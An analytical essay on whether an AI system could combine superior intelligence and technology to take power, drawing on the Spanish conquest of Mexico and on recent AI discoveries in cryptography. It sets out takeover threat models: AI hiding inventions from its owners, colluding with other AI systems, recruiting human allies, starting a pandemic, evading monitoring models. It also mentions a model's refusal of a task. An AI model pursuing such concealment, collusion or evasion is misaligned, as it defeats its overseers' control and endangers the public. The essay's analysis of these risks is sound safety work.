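An invention still has to be manufactured. A Mexica goldsmith who worked out how to make steel in 1519 would have needed iron ore, hotter furnaces, a lot of charcoal and hundreds of trained smiths. Tenochtitlan fell two years later, so his discovery would probably have made no difference. An AI system would be much better off, because it could use existing factories if their owners let it or didn't realise what they were making. But if its design needed a new kind of factory, it would have to wait for people or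 robots to build one.

Militaries are also slow to replace their equipment. The United States still flies B-52 bombers that it built before 1963. An AI system with a ten-year lead in weapons design would therefore have a much smaller lead in deployed weapons.

Software is the main exception. A new way of breaking into computers needs no ore or furnaces, and its inventor can test it in seconds and copy it a million times for almost nothing. If AI gains a technological lead quickly, it will most likely be in software first. Whether it can turn that into a lead in physical weapons will depend partly on who controls the machines it breaks into.

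## Could AI hold cognitive and technological advantages at once?

Cortés had better tools than the Mexica but was not more intelligent. People who worry about AI can accept this and reply that a superintelligence would be more dangerous than Cortés, because it could have both better technology and greater intelligence. The Mapuche could learn to fight as cavalry by imitating their opponents. But if AI were as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees, which can't learn to read, studying its methods would not make us its equals.

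People who got hold of such an AI's inventions could probably use many of them, just as most people who own a refrigerator use it without being able to explain how it works. But they couldn't produce the next inventions as quickly, so the technology gap would keep reopening. This would not happen between two equally intelligent peoples who had learned each other's methods.

The table compares one side with its opponent in four cases.

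| | No better technology | Better technology |
|---|---|---|
| No better mind | Tlaxcala against the Mexica, who had much the same weapons | The Spanish against the Mexica |
| Better mind | Alice, Grace's Stone Age genius, against an average modern person | Humans against chimpanzees |

In mathematics, current AI belongs with Alice, because it has solved problems that no human could. In fields where people are still at least as good, such as inventing new ways to train AI, it belongs with Tlaxcala. No AI system is known to have technology that its owners lack, so none belongs in the right-hand column. Unlike Alice, AI systems have been trained on text about modern technology and use much of it with their owners' permission.

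Grace doubts that greater intelligence generally leads to control. She points out that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats and do not rule them. But elephants don't invent things, so they are a poor guide to what an inventive mind could do.

### The advantages of being software

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists the advantages that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have. It could think faster than people, remember more, copy itself in minutes and avoid some human irrationality. Other writers add better coordination and immunity to human disease. Not all of these are intelligence in the narrow sense. For example, a thousand copies of an average mind could do much more work than one without being any smarter.

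Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could think thousands of times faster than a person, because the switches in a chip flip far faster than neurons fire. This difference in speed is weak evidence, because one useful thought may take a huge number of flips. Better evidence comes from HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. Experts had reviewed it for over two years when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found an improved attack in 60 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Two years is almost 300 times as long as 60 hours, but the experts presumably had other work to do, so the model did not necessarily think 300 times as fast.

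Running many copies of an AI system is expensive, even though making them is easy. Willison (2026), a programmer, reports that the computing for the HAWK attack cost about $100,000, or roughly $1,700 an hour. At that rate, a team of copies working all year would cost about $15 million. A large company could afford many such teams. An AI system acting on its own would first have to earn or steal the money, or break into other people's computers.

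The HAWK project also shows how useful shared knowledge can be. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and he mostly managed the project. The model supplied most of the specialist knowledge. Every copy of the model starts with the same knowledge, but what one copy discovers during a job reaches the others only if that copy shares it or the developer trains a new model.

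Copies of a model can cooperate without always making the same mistake. One of the agents working on HAWK dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work. But a person had given them this task, and it is much less clear that they would cooperate against people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to collude and leave humans out. Kraus replies that there may be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists, and that even imperfect methods of aligning them with human interests might prevent widespread collusion.

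Immunity to disease is the one advantage nobody disputes, since software can't get sick. In the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI system gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. But just as smallpox killed Cortés's allies, a pandemic would kill the people an AI system needs to run power stations and replace broken chips. Immunity would therefore be much more useful to an AI system that had robots to do this work.

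### Who would own what AI invents?

Cortés's men carried their own swords, but AI systems run on chips that people own, in buildings that people guard, and people also own the factories and weapons. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus (2023) compares the AI of many takeover stories to a criminal mastermind so frail that he can't do anything physical without an accomplice or a mechanical aid.

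Grace argues that AI's inventions would not stay with AI either. An ordinary household sells its labour and buys what it needs from others rather than building up a private stock of technology, and Grace sees no more reason for a moderately superhuman AI system to build one. Its work would go to whoever paid for it, and its owners would probably keep the money, because the system wouldn't need wages to motivate it. The one exception she allows is that an AI system that writes advertisements might slip in material that serves its own goals while still doing the job.

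Companies build private stocks of knowledge, so the comparison with a household is too reassuring. A chip manufacturer doesn't publish everything it knows about making chips, and a company with a million AI researchers might keep most of their discoveries to itself. Those discoveries would give the company a technological advantage, but the AI would share in it only if the company allowed that or lost control of the AI.

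Power also depends on permissions. Grace notes that what a person can do in the twenty-first century varies enormously with whether they have a job, money, citizenship or high office, and Patel makes a similar point about authority. AI systems may have none of these. People may also hesitate to employ them in important positions because their values are hard to determine. Grace imagines a future in which AI systems cannot own property or vote and most people distrust them, but the systems speak so movingly about their own oppression that there is a constant risk people will give them power anyway.

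These limits only work if people enforce them. A law against AI systems owning property wouldn't stop one from using a stolen bank account. But the Mexica had no comparable control over the Spanish, because they had never owned the Spanish ships and gunpowder and so could not withhold them.

### People with AI tools

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Grace thinks we should compare advanced AI with people who have AI tools. In her example, an AI system that made pictures on its own initiative would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as AI agents, the agents may never be far ahead of them at important tasks.

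Grace gives three reasons why agents might still do better. First, there may be no equivalent tool, if developers can't give a system the ability without also making it an agent. Second, an agent can keep the final goal in mind at every step. Third, it is easier to use your own ability than to operate a tool. A person who can multiply in their head will do so more often than someone who has to find a calculator. Grace thinks this last reason matters mainly for quick, minor tasks. For a big decision, such as taking out a mortgage, people will go and find the calculator.

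A reader who commented on her essay disagreed, arguing that if an AI system is better than a person, then two AI systems will be better than a person and an AI system, and the person will only slow things down. The HAWK project partly supports this, because almost anyone could have made the main human interventions. According to Willison, these were encouraging the model not to give up and asking for something worth publishing.

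But the researcher was still in charge. Anthropic set the model to work on cryptography and decided what to do with the attack. A person can contribute very little to the thinking and still decide what happens to the result, just as a king can own a fleet without knowing how to sail. This control depends on the AI doing what people want, which it doesn't always do even now. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview at first refused to look for an attack on AES, a very widely used method of encryption. The refusal did no harm, but people who depended on AI to defend them would be in serious trouble if it refused when they needed it.

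### The lattice results

Anthropic's cryptography papers of November 2026 are a good test of who benefits when an AI system makes an important discovery. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. Nobody has built one, but spies can store messages today and decrypt them later, so governments want to replace the encryption early. NIST, the American standards agency, has approved two replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare.

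Both standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break the encryption, an attacker has to solve a problem such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is extremely hard in so many dimensions. The lattices in ML-KEM and ML-DSA have extra algebraic structure that makes them more efficient but might also help an attacker.

An internal research version of Claude found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Its running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as *n*, the size of each structured block, increases. If an ordinary attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2²⁵⁶, which is more than 10⁷⁷. The new algorithm is quasi-polynomial, so its running time grows roughly like *n* to the power of log *n*. If it took exactly that many steps, with base-2 logarithms, the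 same doubling would multiply the work by about 130,000, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2⁸¹.

The real algorithm needs far more computation than this simple version. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a newly formed panel of cryptographers, calls the amount "galactic". Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best older attacks need vastly fewer, and even those are far beyond practical reach. The standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and become more secure by adding blocks, so they don't grow in the way that would give the new algorithm its advantage.

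CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but it doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Both want organisations to continue moving to the new encryption, and NIST wants them to speed up.

The model gained nothing from this discovery that it could use against anyone. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic had the results to itself until 16 November, when it shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the American government. Two weeks later it published four papers. Anthropic could hardly have used the attack in the meantime, since no existing computer can run it.

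Defenders of computer systems probably gained the most, because they learned of a possible weakness long before anyone could exploit it. The other three papers strengthened the case for encryption based on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG advised organisations to use the highest security level they can, to combine methods that rely on different mathematics and to make each method easy to replace. Its members also used AI models to improve the attack and estimate how much computation it would need, so they were an example of Grace's humans with tools.

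Anthropic chose to publish, however, and the attack was harmless. Another company might not publish a discovery that worked.

### Discoveries that stayed secret

Two days after the papers appeared, three American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, then confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery, separate from the lattice results. He said his agency had heard about it through classified channels and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to use it (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026).

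In this case a few people do have knowledge that everyone else lacks and that may be useful for spying, but they are company employees, government officials and some outside experts. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both made unpublished advances, so no single company seems to have all of this knowledge to itself. It isn't public whether they found the same thing. If they did, neither could count on keeping its lead for long, since a third company's AI might find it too.

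Outsiders also began working out the secret the same day. The American advisory told operators of classified and military networks to remove certain kinds of encryption. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the choice of methods that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The advisory doesn't say so, and he may be wrong.

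Something similar had happened with the lattice results. Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a code that anyone can calculate from a text but nobody can feasibly turn back into the text, so he could later prove that he had known the title. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how Michael DeBono used two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable, to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. A title is far less useful than a method, but other researchers can learn from it where to look, and they have AI systems that can help them search.

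### Delegation, allies and secrecy

Human ownership would be much less of an obstacle if people let AI run what they own. A factory's owner has a legal right to its products and to decide how it operates. But if AI systems design the products, control the machines and write the reports, the owner may collect the profits with little idea what the factory is making. The cryptography projects show how far people can already delegate difficult work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says one researcher built a system in which Claude discovered its attack on a reduced version of AES fully autonomously.

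Grace expects distrust to slow this down, because people will often prefer a less capable arrangement they can rely on. That seems likely to hold for a while. But a company that refuses to delegate to AI systems may lose business to one that delegates, and after years of good work the systems would seem trustworthy even if they weren't.

An AI system could also supply the ideas and rely on human allies for factories, which is roughly how Kokotajlo expects a takeover to begin. With a few loyal allies in the right positions, the system might not need to own anything.

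Elkus thinks such plans underestimate how difficult people are. When Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine, he relied on a small circle and on informants who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI system that depended on human agents would have the same trouble, and some of those agents would cheat it. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, have colluded to trick the companies' software into raising fares. People would also have their own machines to help them deceive it.

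These are good reasons to expect an AI system's plans to go wrong quite often, but Elkus admits they don't refute the takeover stories. Cortés won even though many of his allies deserted him for a time. An AI system whose allies left would be in more danger if those allies could switch it off.

A company could keep a discovery secret from the public, though companies do not always succeed at this. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in March 2026 security researchers found almost 3,000 unpublished items from Anthropic in an unsecured online data store, including a draft announcement of Mythos Preview. Even perfect secrecy would give the advantage to the company. For an AI system to hold the advantage alone, it would have to hide the discovery from the people who run its computers.

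Kraus suggests making this harder by having cheap, fast AI models read everything a more powerful system remembers or writes. The precaution is sensible but works only if the cheap models can recognise a dangerous idea and will report it. Secrecy towards outsiders could also help an AI system indirectly, because fewer people could notice that something was wrong.

### What having both would require

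An AI system, or a group of them, would have both advantages over humanity if all of the following were true:

- It is better than people at the kinds of thinking that a conflict requires, such as hacking, weapons design and politics, even when they have help from the best AI that obeys them.
- It uses this ability to invent something that would matter in a conflict.
- It can hide the invention from its owners, or use it without their being able to stop it.
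- It has the computers, factories or human helpers needed to make the invention work.
- It can act before other people or AI systems catch up.

Of these conditions, better thinking has the strongest evidence, but that evidence comes mainly from mathematics and cryptography. The lattice results met none of the other conditions, because the attack was impractical and Anthropic knew about it from the start.

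The conditions are not independent, so it would be a mistake to give each one a probability and multiply them. An AI system that was far enough ahead to invent a decisive weapon would probably also be better at hiding it and at persuading people to build it. If people kept close control of their AI systems, several of the conditions would probably fail together.

The conditions are easiest to meet with software, which needs no factory. If an AI system found a practical way to break common encryption and kept it secret, the method could be useful for years. The system would have both advantages in that field until somebody else's AI found the method too.
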